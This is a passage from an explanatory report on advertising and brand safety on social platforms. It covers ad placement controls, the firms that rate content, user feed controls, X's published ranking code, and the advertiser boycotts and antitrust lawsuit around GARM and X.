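YouTube's figure also has the stronger outside check. The Media Rating Council, an industry body that audits audience measurement, has accredited YouTube's brand safety controls for six years in a row and extended the accreditation to Shorts in May 2026. Google's *YouTube earns industry's first MRC accreditation for short-form video* presents this as assurance that campaigns run near appropriate content. The letter to Google from the council's chief executive, Ivie (2026), is narrower. It covers the inventory filter and the error rate, and excludes live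 streams, YouTube Kids and videos shown outside YouTube.

YouTube leaves live streams out of its error rate, which matters for harmful drama because humiliation streams are live. It also leaves out deleted and private videos. If a creator posts something appalling and deletes it after an outcry, as Logan Paul did in 2018, the ads that ran beside it may never count as errors. Advertisers can exclude ordinary videos by keyword, but not Shorts.

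TikTok has had an inventory filter since 2022, and in late October 2026 it opened a brand safety centre with guides and videos for marketers. *TikTok adds new brand safety resources* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the new tools, but they mostly protect a company's trademarks, copyright and products from counterfeiters and would not help a company whose ad ran after a cruel video.

### Meta's disappearing exclusions

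Advertisers could once completely exclude any of Meta's placements, but Meta has been taking that control away. A placement is Meta's term for a type of position in its apps, such as Facebook's search results or the breaks between Reels. Excluding one was a crude way for advertisers to avoid content they distrusted.

In October 2025, Meta introduced a setting that lets up to 5% of a campaign's budget go to each placement the advertiser has excluded, so an advertiser that excluded four placements could have up to 20% of its budget spent on them. PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90%* (2026) reports that the setting is on by default. Meta's *Introducing Limited Spend on Excluded Placements in Marketing API* (2025) specifies that advertisers who buy through the company's programming interface must switch it on themselves.

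In August 2026 Meta began warning some advertisers that it would entirely remove the options to exclude placements and whole apps, Social Media Today reported. By 12 October, according to *Meta offers updated ad placement control guidance* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta had removed the placement option from campaigns aimed at engagement, leads, app promotion or sales, but not from those aimed at awareness or traffic. Meta's October guidance suggests other ways to keep some control, such as tailoring an ad's images and video to each placement.

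Advertisers can still lower their bid for a placement, but by no more than 90%. An advertiser that normally bids $10 can cut its bid for Reels to $1, but it will still win whenever nobody else bids more. Lowering bids therefore doesn't work for a company that wants no ads there.

Meta's reason for the change is performance. In its own experiment, campaigns in which its software chose among all placements cost 11.7% less on average for each result, such as a purchase. Meta has not published the size of the experiment or how placements were chosen for the other campaigns, so advertisers cannot tell whether to expect the same saving.

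After the change, advertisers still have the filter in the table above and their blocklists of particular publishers, and Meta's *Brand Safety and Suitability* (2025) describes how to combine the two. But a company that avoided Reels because it distrusted the videos must now rely on Meta's software to classify each one correctly, and Meta warns advertisers that "we can't guarantee that all content and publishers will be compliant" with their standards.

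### Ads in the wrong places

Independent checks have repeatedly found ads in places these controls should have blocked. In August 2023, ads ran on a pro-Nazi account on X. Fortune (2023) reported that one of the advertisers, a trade association for internet and television companies, had paid for keyword exclusions and restricted placement. The association suspended its advertising on X.

The research firm Adalytics looked for brand safety failures on the open web, and its *“AI” brand safety technology* describes an IKEA ad on a wiki page whose title called for the lynching of Black people. Code on the page connected to IAS's servers, and the ad carried a reference to DoubleVerify. Other brands with ads on such pages confirmed that they were paying for screening before and after bidding. According to AdExchanger's *Adalytics Report Challenges Verifiers And Pubs That Claim 100% Brand-Safe Media*,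 DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had "manipulated" the outcomes by seeking out pages that no normal campaign would reach in volume.

That reply is fair about frequency, because a search for bad pages cannot show how common they are. But it doesn't explain why software that reads text let through a racist threat in a page's title. Perhaps the software had not scanned the page. When Digiday asked DoubleVerify and IAS how their software evaluates pages, and whether it scans them occasionally or in real time, neither answered directly.

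A later Adalytics investigation had more serious findings. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined images that Adalytics had reported and believed they met Canada's legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Digiday reported that major brands' ads had run alongside explicit and harmful content, and that the findings drew attention from Congress.

Audits of misinformation can also estimate how common misplaced ads are. For *Before & After* (2024), researchers visited misinformation sites with invented user profiles and recorded the ads. One profile, of a man in Greece, saw ads for the shopping app Temu on 86 of the sites, or 22%. Ads from 23 of the world's largest companies also appeared. Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?* compared low-credibility and high-credibility sources in Europe:

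| Where | Low-credibility sources earning ad money | High-credibility sources earning ad money |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube channels | 55.6% | 75.0% |
| Websites with Google display ads | 48.1% | 79.2% |
| Facebook pages | 41.7% | 68.3% |

The YouTube and Facebook figures cover only channels and pages eligible to earn. Low-credibility sources earn money less often, either because the rules have some effect or because these sources apply less often, but about half of them still get paid. Science Feedback also found that, on X and YouTube, likely scams and dubious health products made up similar proportions of the ads beside low-credibility and more credible sources. If respectable advertisers were avoiding low-credibility sources, scams should have made up a larger share of the ads there. Professional ad buyers told the researchers that advertisers mostly rely on the platforms' default settings.

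A brand that has decided to avoid X may still appear there through an ordinary Google campaign, because X sells many of its ad slots through Google's ad system, as PPC Land's *Google Ads quietly buys ads on X* (2026) explains. To prevent this, the brand must add X's web addresses and apps to an exclusion list in every relevant campaign.

According to Rijo, the filters also rated "AI slop", meaning low-quality pages that software generates in bulk, as top grade more than 70% of the time. The filters look for forbidden subjects, so a low-quality page about garden furniture, which contains none, can score better than a careful report on a murder trial.

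### News that loses ads

Much of the harm from cautious ad placement falls on lawful reporting. Smith, Grossman and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles*, collected the ratings that DoubleVerify, IAS and Oracle gave to 4,352 articles on 51 news sites. They could see these ratings because some publishers pass them to Google's ad software through the reader's browser. Of the articles, 44% had been rated unsafe by at least one of the three firms. The share was 52% on sites that concentrate on breaking and general news.

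The firms often disagreed. Two firms that rated the same article reached different verdicts 23% of the time. When all three rated it, at least one differed from the others 42% of the time, partly because there was a third opinion. With only two possible verdicts, any split among three firms leaves two of the three pairs in disagreement, so 42% corresponds to an average of about 28% for each pair. The firms disagreed more about the reasons. When at least one firm flagged an article for a particular category, two firms disagreed about that category in 62% of cases. They disagreed most about hate speech, where ratings were inconsistent 87% of the time.

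For example, Oracle rated one Forbes article about crime unsafe because of the crime, IAS rated it unsafe with a low risk of violence, and DoubleVerify rated it safe. An article that one firm flags loses only the advertisers who use that firm and avoid that category, so a 44% rate doesn't mean that publishers lose 44% of their bids. The sample also covers only sites that chose to collect the ratings, and one of the researchers works for DeepSee.io, an advertising data company. Still, when the firms disagree this much, an article's income can depend on which firm its potential advertisers hire.

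The best-known estimate of what overcautious keyword blocking costs publishers is weak. CHEQ, a firm that sells ad verification, calculated that it cost US news publishers $2.8 billion in 2019, a year when they earned $12 billion from digital ads. Keyword lists certainly block some harmless articles, such as one on breast cancer research because it contains the word "breast". But CHEQ was promoting a more sophisticated replacement for these lists, and its total depends on what the blocked slots would have earned. Advertisers who avoid one article often buy space on another, sometimes from the same publisher.

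Smith and colleagues' results suggest that newer software, meant to fix the keyword problem, has replaced obvious mistakes with less visible ones. A publisher can work out that a word triggered a blocklist, but not why two AI systems rated the same story differently. Similar mistakes affect individual creators. An earlier study by Bishop, which Smith and colleagues cite, found that a tool for rating influencers for sponsors marked down LGBTQ creators because words such as "queer" and "gay" were on its list.

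### Does the post next door hurt the brand?

Much of the effort to keep ads away from risky content is wasted if people don't hold advertisers responsible for what surrounds their ads. The academic evidence on whether they do is mixed. In a 2021 experiment that Park and De Freitas describe, Lee, Kim and Lim showed people ads next to upsetting posts, such as a pet ad beside a post about animal abuse. Participants said they were more likely to speak badly of the brand. But they couldn't scroll past, as people can in a real feed.

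Grewal, Stephen and Vana found in 2025 that even unrelated content can reduce trust, using examples such as a clothing ad beside a news post on the health risks of vaping. The effect was smaller for stronger brands. The vaping post was legitimate and useful journalism, but if advertisers act on such findings, they will avoid unpleasant news along with cruel entertainment.

By contrast, Bellman and colleagues reported in 2018 that ads shown before "unsafe" YouTube videos were no less effective than other ads. The findings may differ because the studies measured different things. People asked about a brand's judgement will think about the neighbouring video, whereas people waiting for a video to start may not connect the two. Few studies measure sales on real platforms, and Park and De Freitas's field tests cover comments under the ad, which are more closely tied to the brand than the next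 post in the feed.

Most of the research that verification firms publish measures how worried marketers are. DoubleVerify surveyed 1,970 marketing decision-makers in 21 countries in 2025 and found that nearly two-thirds of those who advertise on social media worried about brand suitability. In an IAS survey, 53% of US media experts named ads appearing next to unsuitable content as a top challenge for 2026. Both firms sell services meant to address this problem, and marketers' worries are not evidence that customers care about it.

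Johnson, Voorhees and Khodakarami surveyed more than 200 decision-makers at companies that spend over $10 million a year on advertising. More than 80% were concerned about brand safety, and on average they said they would pay a premium of nearly 50% for a guarantee that their ads would appear only beside safe content. Facebook would need to charge about 37% more per ad to cover what it lost in the experiment that hid toxic posts, so a cleaner feed would pay for itself if advertisers actually paid that premium. But they were offering to pay for safe content beside their own ads, which a platform can sell them without cleaning up the rest of the feed.

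The backlash looks stronger when people learn where a company's advertising money goes. In *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ahmad, Sen and colleagues let participants choose a gift card from one of several companies. They then told some participants that the company's ads had appeared on misinformation websites, and let everyone change their choice. Those who had been told were more likely to switch. A separate survey found that most company decision-makers didn't know their ads ran on such sites and strongly preferred to avoid them.

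The experiment gave people the information just before they chose, which rarely happens in a shop. Its result therefore suggests that the main danger to a brand is exposure by a newspaper or campaign group, rather than the reaction of each person who sees the ad. The result also concerns funding, which placement controls handle badly where creators are paid from a shared pool, as on Shorts. An advertiser there can keep its ad away from every feud video and still help to pay the people who made them.

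### Safer ads and less pressure on the feed

Placement controls can make drama profitable for a platform that would otherwise lose money on it. Suppose a feed sells 100 ads at $1 each, and adding feuds and humiliation clips lets it sell 10 more. Without controls, any ad might appear beside the drama. If that makes all advertisers cut their bids by 10%, the platform earns 110 × $0.90 = $99, which is $1 less than before. With controls that work, wary advertisers keep buying the first 100 slots at full price, and if less cautious ones buy the other 10 at half price, the platform earns $105.

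As in Madio and Quinn's model, the controls have turned a loss into a profit without changing what users see. Advertisers with good controls also have less reason to complain about the feed.

Some pressure remains, because slots beside drama still sell at a discount. If drama displaces ordinary posts until 20 of the 110 slots are beside it, the platform earns $90 + $10 = $100 and gains nothing. With more than 20, it earns less than $100. Controls therefore work best for a platform that carries a modest amount of drama, and stop protecting one whose feed is full of it. Makers of long YouTube videos may also earn less because of the discount, while on Shorts the pool spreads it over everyone.

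Defenders of placement controls reply that things would be worse without them, because brands would leave or press platforms to remove whole subjects. Brands did leave X. In a 2024 Kantar survey, the share of marketers planning to cut spending on X in 2025 was 26 percentage points higher than the share planning to raise it (CNN, 2024). Only 4% thought that ads on X were safe for brands, compared with 39% for Google. EMARKETER estimates that X's annual ad revenue fell from $2.43 billion in 2021 to $1.25 billion in 2025. In January 2026, X's head of advertising said that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned.

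That history only partly supports the first half of the reply. X had offered keyword controls and outside measurement since early 2023, and its advertisers kept leaving, so controls alone did not keep them. Their return coincided with better tools, but also with X's lawsuit against advertisers. The departures might also have pressured X to improve the feed, although it lost nearly half of its ad revenue without reversing its approach to moderation.

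The second half of the reply is stronger. Blunt demands have done damage, as when YouTube cut off pay to thousands of small channels after the 2017 boycott, or when advertisers blocked articles about Covid-19. The pandemic also hastened the adoption of graded tiers, which let a company avoid gory war footage and still fund a feature about the war. So for news, better controls improve on the likely alternatives, provided the ratings are accurate.

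Harmful drama, unlike journalism, does not need protection from blunt removal. Losing advertiser pressure is a real drawback here, and placement controls offer little in return to viewers or the people being humiliated. A platform could reduce the conflict by letting advertisers withhold the money they pay into the pool from creators they exclude. Makers of drama would then lose some revenue even on Shorts, and advertisers would have a reason to care which videos they were funding.

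## User controls and published ranking rules

Advertisers have had filters for years, and platforms now offer users similar choices over their own feeds. A platform can keep its default ranking while letting each user choose a different one. It can also publish its ranking rules so that outsiders can check them.

### What users can change

Facebook's main control, Your Algorithm, lists the topics its software infers a user likes, and the user can add or remove topics. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that since October users can also type requests to a chatbot in ordinary words. Requests take effect at once in the main feed and in Reels. When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" on a post, Facebook may now ask what they liked or disliked about it. Instagram has had a similar topic list for Reels since December 2025.

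On Threads, Meta's text app, users can ask to see more or less of a subject by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that each request expires after 72 hours. Someone who wanted to avoid a subject for a year would have to post about 122 public requests, which makes the feature a poor way to ask for fewer posts about an illness or a bereavement.

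Topic lists work poorly for filtering out harmful drama, because a feud can be about cooking, football or anything else. A plain-language request such as "fewer videos of people humiliating each other" describes the problem better, but software still has to recognise those videos, and it will make the same mistakes as the classifiers that platforms use for demotion.

Bluesky gives users the most freedom, since anyone can build and share a feed. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users. In September 2026, Jonathan Stray, who led the six-month test of alternative rankers, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University introduced MySky. It lets Bluesky users see how their feed works and change it, according to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer,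 2026).

The oldest alternative is a feed in time order. The European Union requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling, and a time-ordered feed is the simplest kind.

### Why the default matters most

There are few figures on how many people use these controls. The best available estimate is that 1% to 10% of Twitter's users opted out of its engagement-ranked feed. Some of the others probably liked the feed, but many may never have found the setting or thought about it.

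Low use limits what a control can achieve. Suppose 5% of users turn on a setting that halves the harmful drama they see. If they saw an average amount before, total views of drama fall by 2.5%. Changing the default to show 10% less drama reduces those views by 9.5%, even if 5% of users switch back. The gap is probably wider in practice, because people who turn on such a setting likely watched little drama already. Creators would hardly notice a 2.5% loss and would have little reason to change what they make.

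Companies are more willing to offer a time-ordered feed as an option than to make it the default, because an option that few users choose has little effect on total time spent. If 5% of users chose the feed and spent 20% less time on the platform, the reduction found in the 2020 Facebook experiment, total time would fall by only 1%.

### What time-ordered feeds did

The 2020 experiment that Guess and others (2023) described in *Science* is still the largest public test of a time-ordered feed. The researchers enrolled more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram, and gave a random share of them a time-ordered feed for three months around the US presidential election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge and polarisation did not change measurably.

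Bagchi and others (2024) later pointed out that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation, so the ordinary feed probably contained less of it than normal. The experiment also moved only a small share of users to a time-ordered feed, and creators had no reason to respond. It therefore cannot show what people would post if everyone had such a feed.

Gauthier and others (2026) ran their seven-week test on X in 2023, with about 5,000 American users. People who moved from the time-ordered feed to the algorithmic one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on some issues, while people who moved the other way showed no comparable change. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched it off. If that is right, a time-ordered feed still reflects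 the earlier default, because it draws on the accounts the user follows.

### Helping people say what they want

A control that accepts any request is useful only if people can describe the feed they want. Popowski and colleagues tested whether an interview helps them do so. They asked 400 Americans who regularly used X to describe a feed in writing. A random half then answered questions from a language model about the purpose of the feed, its topics, and the tone and qualities they wanted in a post. The other half got written advice to consider the same things and described the feed again.

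Software built a feed from each description, using a fixed set of 10,000 to 20,000 Bluesky posts. It first discarded irrelevant posts, then scored the rest. Participants saw their two feeds side by side, in random order, and rated the top 20 posts in each.

| How participants made their second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
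| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who had the interview approved of 56% of the posts in the resulting feed, compared with 50% in the feed from their first description. They disapproved of 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. Written advice made no measurable difference.

The gains came from details that people had forgotten to mention. One participant asked for local news without saying where, and the interviewer found out they meant northeast Ohio. Another asked for sports and got mostly soccer until the interviewer learned that they preferred American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Facebook's chatbot could help in the same way if it asks enough follow-up questions.

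Some participants found the feed from the interview repetitive, and a few got no posts because their requests ruled out everything available. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had spent longer on it.

A larger limit is that each participant designed both of the feeds they compared, so the experiment does not show that people prefer a feed they describe to one a platform would choose for them. Participants rated the feeds in a single session, not after a month of use. The posts were text only, which leaves out video, where much harmful drama appears.

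### What outsiders learned from X's code

Published ranking rules help even people who would never build their own feed. When Twitter released its code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that predicted negative feedback had a high weight, so users learned that tapping "not interested" was worth the effort.

Most companies disclose much less. In 2023 Meta published 22 "system cards", which explain in general terms how its software ranks posts and name some of the predictions it uses. Readers can't work out which posts will rank highest from such a list without knowing the weights. In the invented example, the tutorial and the feud clip tie at a comment weight of 4.25, so a reader who knows only that comments count can't tell which would rank first.

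X has gone further, in steps:

| Release | What X published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code, with engagement weights in a separate file | The trained model, its data and some settings |
| September 2025 | An update that added labels from Grok | The working weights, the model and Grok's instructions |
| January 2026 | New code for a Grok-based feed | The weights, the trained model and its training data |
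| August 2026 | Working weights, filtering code and a way for users to check their own posts for restrictions | Outside confirmation that the live feed uses them |

In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined about 615,000 lines of X's public code from September 2025. Starting from the finished feed, they traced each decision back to its source, but at 13 points they could go no further because X had withheld something. For example, all 30 ranking weights were set to zero in the public code, and X fills in the real values elsewhere.

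Researchers still learned things from the code that users had not been told. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer has those boosts, but the ranking model still receives each author's verification status, with an unknown effect. Bekavac and Mayer also found a Grok label for each post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and they found nothing that contradicts this. The code can also log how many left, right and neutral posts each viewer was shown, but this is off by default.

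Outsiders can also mistake old code for live rules. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 references to settings in parts of the program that no longer run. Their audit did not cover X's separate January 2026 code, so the weights X published in August do not fill the gaps they listed in the older system.

Even complete code leaves out what the model has learned. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quoted Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz: "We have the code to run the algorithm, but we don't have the model". A model can learn to favour anger even if no line of code mentions anger. Researchers collected what Twitter users saw, asked them about it, and found that the feed favoured anger.

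Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026) indicates that X has also said it would consider code changes that outsiders propose. But as a commenter there objected, nobody can run an altered version on X's own users and posts. Bluesky does let people run altered ranking code on its users and posts.

### How published weights help people game them

Creators who know the exact weights can work out which action raises a post's score with the least effort. Mick listed X's December weights as 0.708 for a like and 20 for copying the link. Under those weights, a post with a 5% predicted chance of a like and a 0.2% predicted chance of a copied link scores 0.035 + 0.040 = 0.075, leaving out every other action.

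If the creator adds "copy the link so you don't lose this" and the predicted chance of copying rises to 0.4%, the score rises by about half, to 0.115. To gain as much from likes, the creator would have to raise the chance of a like from 5% to about 10.6%. Without the published weights, most creators would probably have worked on likes.

Asking readers to copy a post's link takes time to work, because the formula uses predictions and the model first has to learn that people do copy links from such posts. Once many creators do this, a copied link no longer indicates that a post was useful, and the company has to reduce the weight it gives to copied links or detect the posts that beg for them. X does some of this detection. According to Mick, Grok labels posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. In July, X also began using Grok to identify accounts that solicit engagement and remove them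 from its revenue-sharing programme, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection*.

This response shifts part of the secrecy from the ranking weights to Grok's judgments. Anyone can read the weight given to a copied link, but Grok decides which posts count as soliciting link copies. The code that Bekavac and Mayer audited also did not define what Grok should count as "spam" or "low quality".

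Secrecy does not prevent gaming, though. Engadget found that the January release set off long threads of advice even though it had no weights. One thread, with more than 350,000 views, told people that X rewards those who "conversate". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that such conclusions could not be drawn from the release. Partial disclosure like this gives creators rumours to act on and auditors very little to work with. Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), a trade press article, gave posting advice based on X's disclosures within four days of the August release.

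The risk of gaming is a weaker argument against publishing ranking weights than it may seem, provided the company keeps the list up to date. X's weight on "not interested" changed four times between August and early December, so a list published once would soon have misled readers. Users are less certain to benefit directly, because easier gaming leaves them no better off in Immorlica and colleagues' model.

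X's checking tool avoids most of this problem. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how users can check whether X has restricted their own posts, so a creator can learn of a restriction without knowing the classifier's threshold.

### Objections to leaving it to users

Controls shift work to users, and the people most upset by a feed may be the least able to spend time adjusting it. When critics complain about the default, a company can also point to a control that few people use. Popowski and colleagues' interview shows that a platform could take on part of the work of adjusting a feed by asking users better questions. This would cost money, since their system took several minutes to rate the posts for one feed.

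A more serious objection is that no user setting protects third parties. The person in a humiliation clip is not helped when one viewer filters it out, and a viewer who enjoys such clips can ask for more of them. Popowski and colleagues warn that people could use shared feeds to harass others by gathering posts from small accounts whose owners never expected a large audience. Protecting those people requires rules that apply to everyone's feed.

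Advertisers may also find placements harder to predict. If a tenth of the posts in a feed are feuds, scattered at random, an ad between two posts has no feud next to it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If a user asks for feuds and they make up half the posts, that falls to 25%. Placement controls can still keep a cautious brand out of the other 75% of ad slots, but the platform then has fewer slots to sell to that brand. Chronological feeds also bring mixed results for brands, since Facebook users who had them in the 2020 experiment saw less incivility but more content from untrustworthy sources.

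## Pressure from sponsors and advertisers, and its antitrust limits

When a viewer filters humiliation clips out of their feed, the clips still earn money from everyone else's views. Sponsors can cut off part of that money by dropping a creator, and advertisers can do so by pausing their spending on a platform. Companies can also act together, through a boycott or an industry standard for what members should not fund.

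Supporters of such pressure argue that brands pay for the content and are entitled to stop. Brands can also act within hours, whereas the court in Nice did not convict the two streamers who abused Raphael Graven until a year after his death. A creator who loses a sponsor can still publish, so no official has to decide which lawful posts people may see.

Platforms can ignore one company more easily than a hundred, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competing companies. Since 2024, lawsuits and government orders in the United States have made the more coordinated forms of pressure much riskier.

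### Conduct clauses and vetting scores

A conduct clause in a sponsorship contract lets the sponsor end the deal, and sometimes recover its fee, if the creator's behaviour could damage the brand. Suppose a feud would bring a creator an extra $3,000 in ad revenue, and a sponsor still owes that creator $20,000. The creator would lose money on average if the feud had more than a 15% chance of ending the deal. If the sponsor could also reclaim $10,000 it has already paid, the threshold would fall to 10%.

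These clauses are better suited to dealing with harmful drama than most platform rules because they can cover a creator's conduct across many videos and several platforms, and someone at the sponsor can find out who got hurt. But they have no effect on creators who live on gifts from viewers, as the streamers on Graven's channel largely did.

Sponsors have to monitor creators to enforce a contract clause. *Influencer management tools* (Bishop, 2021) cites a template contract in which creators accept that "we will be monitoring your Posts". L'Oréal's chief digital officer wanted to know what influencers had posted on any social platform, website, blog or forum. Few sponsors can check that much material by hand, so many buy software that does it.

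Bishop spent a month in 2019 with full access to one such tool, a British product called Peg. It scored creators' appeal, risk and employability using data from their profiles and past campaigns. Its brand safety page tracked a creator's profanity, press coverage and audience backlash.

Such a score is cheap and lets a sponsor consider creators it has never heard of. Bishop objects that the tools present subjective judgements as neutral data and deepen existing inequalities of sexuality, class and race. Creators can do little about the data the tools produce. The study covers one tool as it worked in 2019. Newer software may interpret context better, but creators still cannot correct a score if they cannot see it.

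Conflicts between creators can distort measures of backlash. Suppose a creator with millions of followers mocks a smaller one, and thousands of fans flood the smaller creator's comments with abuse. The target could get a worse backlash score than the instigator, and a sponsor that relied on the score would drop the wrong person.

Sponsors also punish conduct that harms nobody. Bishop recalls that the singer Miley Cyrus reportedly lost a deal with Walmart when her image became more sexual. Sponsors aim to avoid embarrassment, which only sometimes coincides with protecting people from cruelty.

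### One advertiser's pause

An advertiser that pauses its spending on a platform usually does little direct damage, because the next-highest bidder takes its ad slots. If the advertiser would have paid $6 per thousand views and the next bidder pays $5.50, the platform loses 50 cents per thousand, or about 8%. The publicity may hurt more than the lost revenue, especially if reporters ask other advertisers whether they will follow.

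The pause also costs the advertiser sales, which creates a free-rider problem. Suppose that a platform would clean up its feed if 200 of its 1,000 advertisers paused, that a cleaner feed is worth $30,000 to each advertiser, and that a pause costs each one $20,000. If all 1,000 paused, each would come out $10,000 ahead. But a company that keeps advertising while 200 others pause gets the full $30,000. Each company therefore does better by not pausing, unless it expects its own pause to bring the total to 200.

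A company is most likely to pause its advertising when its own reputation is at stake, as when reporters find its ads beside extremist posts. The pause tends to end when the coverage does. Campaigners who want lasting changes need many companies to commit at once.

### Stop Hate for Profit

In June 2020, civil rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change launched Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign asking companies to stop buying ads on Facebook for the month of July. More than 1,000 companies joined, among them Verizon, Patagonia and The North Face. Unilever stopped its US ads on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter for the rest of the year.

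The organisers wanted Facebook to appoint a senior executive with civil rights expertise and accept regular independent audits of hate and misinformation. They also wanted it to stop recommending groups devoted to hate and to refund advertisers whose ads had run beside posts it later removed for breaking its rules.

Facebook's share price fell about 8% on the day of Unilever's announcement and recovered within two weeks. Ad revenue grew 10% from a year earlier in the second quarter of 2020 and 22% in the third, which included the boycott. Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers at the time, and the 100 largest provided about 16% of its revenue. If all 100 had left for a month and nobody had bought their slots, quarterly revenue would have fallen by about 5%. The boycott may have cost Facebook some revenue, but too little to stand out while the pandemic was pushing shoppers and advertisers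 online.

In late June Facebook widened its ban on hateful ads, said it would label newsworthy posts that broke its rules, and agreed to let the Media Rating Council audit its brand safety controls. It later created the post of vice president for civil rights, and in October it banned Holocaust denial. The boycott was only one possible cause of these changes, since Facebook had commissioned a civil rights audit two years earlier and published the final report that July. The organisers met Mark Zuckerberg during the boycott and said afterwards that he had offered them little.

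The campaign's short commitment was its main weakness. A company that knows a boycott will last a month can wait for it to end. But with a longer commitment, members would have lost more sales, and fewer would probably have joined.

### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

GARM tried to make the pressure permanent. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body based in Belgium, set it up in June 2019. Its members included major advertising associations, agencies and the large platforms themselves, according to *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025), which compares GARM with the Facebook boycott. The six largest agency groups, which buy ad space for advertisers, were all founding members: WPP, Publicis, Omnicom, Interpublic (IPG), Dentsu and Havas.

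GARM asked platforms for common definitions, whereas the boycott's organizers had asked for specific reforms. A platform can't build a different filter for each of a thousand advertisers, but it can build one with three settings if the advertisers agree on what the settings mean. These definitions were GARM's clearest achievement, since Meta's inventory filter still follows its tiers. They also solved part of the free-rider problem, because each advertiser could use them without first giving up sales.

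Nobody has published a reliable estimate of GARM's effect on platforms' revenue. The framework probably helped large platforms sell ads, since it reassured cautious brands without requiring the platforms to remove anything. Publishers whose work fell into the sensitive categories could lose money. US regulators allege that conservative sites' ad sales fell sharply while GARM was developing its "misinformation" category, which it added in June 2022. The timing alone doesn't establish that GARM caused any drop, and other changes in the market could have contributed.

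The misinformation category also shows how advertisers' commercial preferences can substitute for the public interest. Advertisers can reasonably refuse to fund scams, but an advertising trade body has no special authority to decide which political outlets mislead their readers. Hill notes that campaigners have treated advertisers as allies because advertisers seem to have a stake in civility, but also cites evidence that half-hearted standards of this kind can have far-reaching effects on creators' incomes and the economics of journalism.

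In a report published on 10 July 2024, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee accused the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) of coordinating efforts to cut off revenue from disfavoured outlets. X sued in August, and the World Federation of Advertisers, which ran GARM, closed it within days. The federation has always maintained that members were free to accept or reject GARM's standards.

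### The advertisers who left X

A first wave of advertisers left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. X's complaint alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising in November and December of that year and that dozens more cut back substantially, according to MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit*. A second wave followed in November 2023, when the watchdog group Media Matters reported that ads for Apple, IBM, Oracle and other brands had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. Musk then directed an obscenity at the departing advertisers.

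X did much worse than Facebook had in 2020, partly because Twitter relied more heavily on brand campaigns by large companies. Facebook had millions of small businesses bidding for any slot a big brand gave up. Advertisers also left X without announcing an end date, and its owner kept giving them new reasons to stay away. EMARKETER estimates that X's US ad revenue almost halved between 2021 and 2025.

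There is no independent count of how many advertisers came back. X claimed that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned, but a company that came back with a tenth of its old budget would count as one return, so revenue could still be much lower than before.

An advertiser may return to a platform without being satisfied with its content. Techdirt, a technology blog whose commentary on the case is hostile to Musk, refers to reports that X's sales staff threatened to add companies to the lawsuit if they did not buy ads. If so, some of the advertisers that returned did so to avoid being sued.

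### X's lawsuit

X accused the federation and a group of advertisers of conspiring to withhold billions of dollars. The advertisers included Mars, Nestlé, Shell, CVS, Lego, Colgate-Palmolive, Tyson and Pinterest, which also competes with X. X sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

A private company suing under Section 1 must prove that the defendants made an agreement that harmed competition. It must also show that its own loss results from that harm, a requirement known as antitrust injury. A restaurant that loses half its customers to a better one next door would fail this test, because competition caused the loss.

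The advertisers disputed that they had agreed on anything, arguing that the complaint gave no names, date or place for any agreement. Eighteen companies can leave a platform in the same two months because they have read the same news. One of X's own exhibits, quoted by Techdirt, shows GARM's leader telling an advertiser that such decisions were up to each member.

On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle of the federal district court in Dallas dismissed the suit without needing to settle that dispute. She reasoned that X had not described an antitrust injury, even if the companies had organised a boycott. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) reports that this reasoning applied even if X had lost revenue or had to cut its prices.

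Boyle considered how a boycott of X might have reduced competition by helping a rival platform corner the market for ad space. But X had not alleged that any rival arranged the boycott, or that advertisers chose Pinterest as part of an agreement to avoid X. In an earlier case, by contrast, a large hospital wanted a competing hospital shut out so that it could charge more.

The boycott could also have stopped other companies from buying ads on X. Boyle contrasted the boycott with a 1914 Supreme Court case in which lumber retailers had combined against wholesalers who sold directly to the public. X's customers had organised GARM themselves, so it did not stand between X and its customers. They had decided not to buy, and X remained free to sell to anyone else. Simpson Thacher (2026), Tyson's law firm, quotes Boyle as writing that X's only complaint was that "its customers collectively chose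 X's competitors over X".

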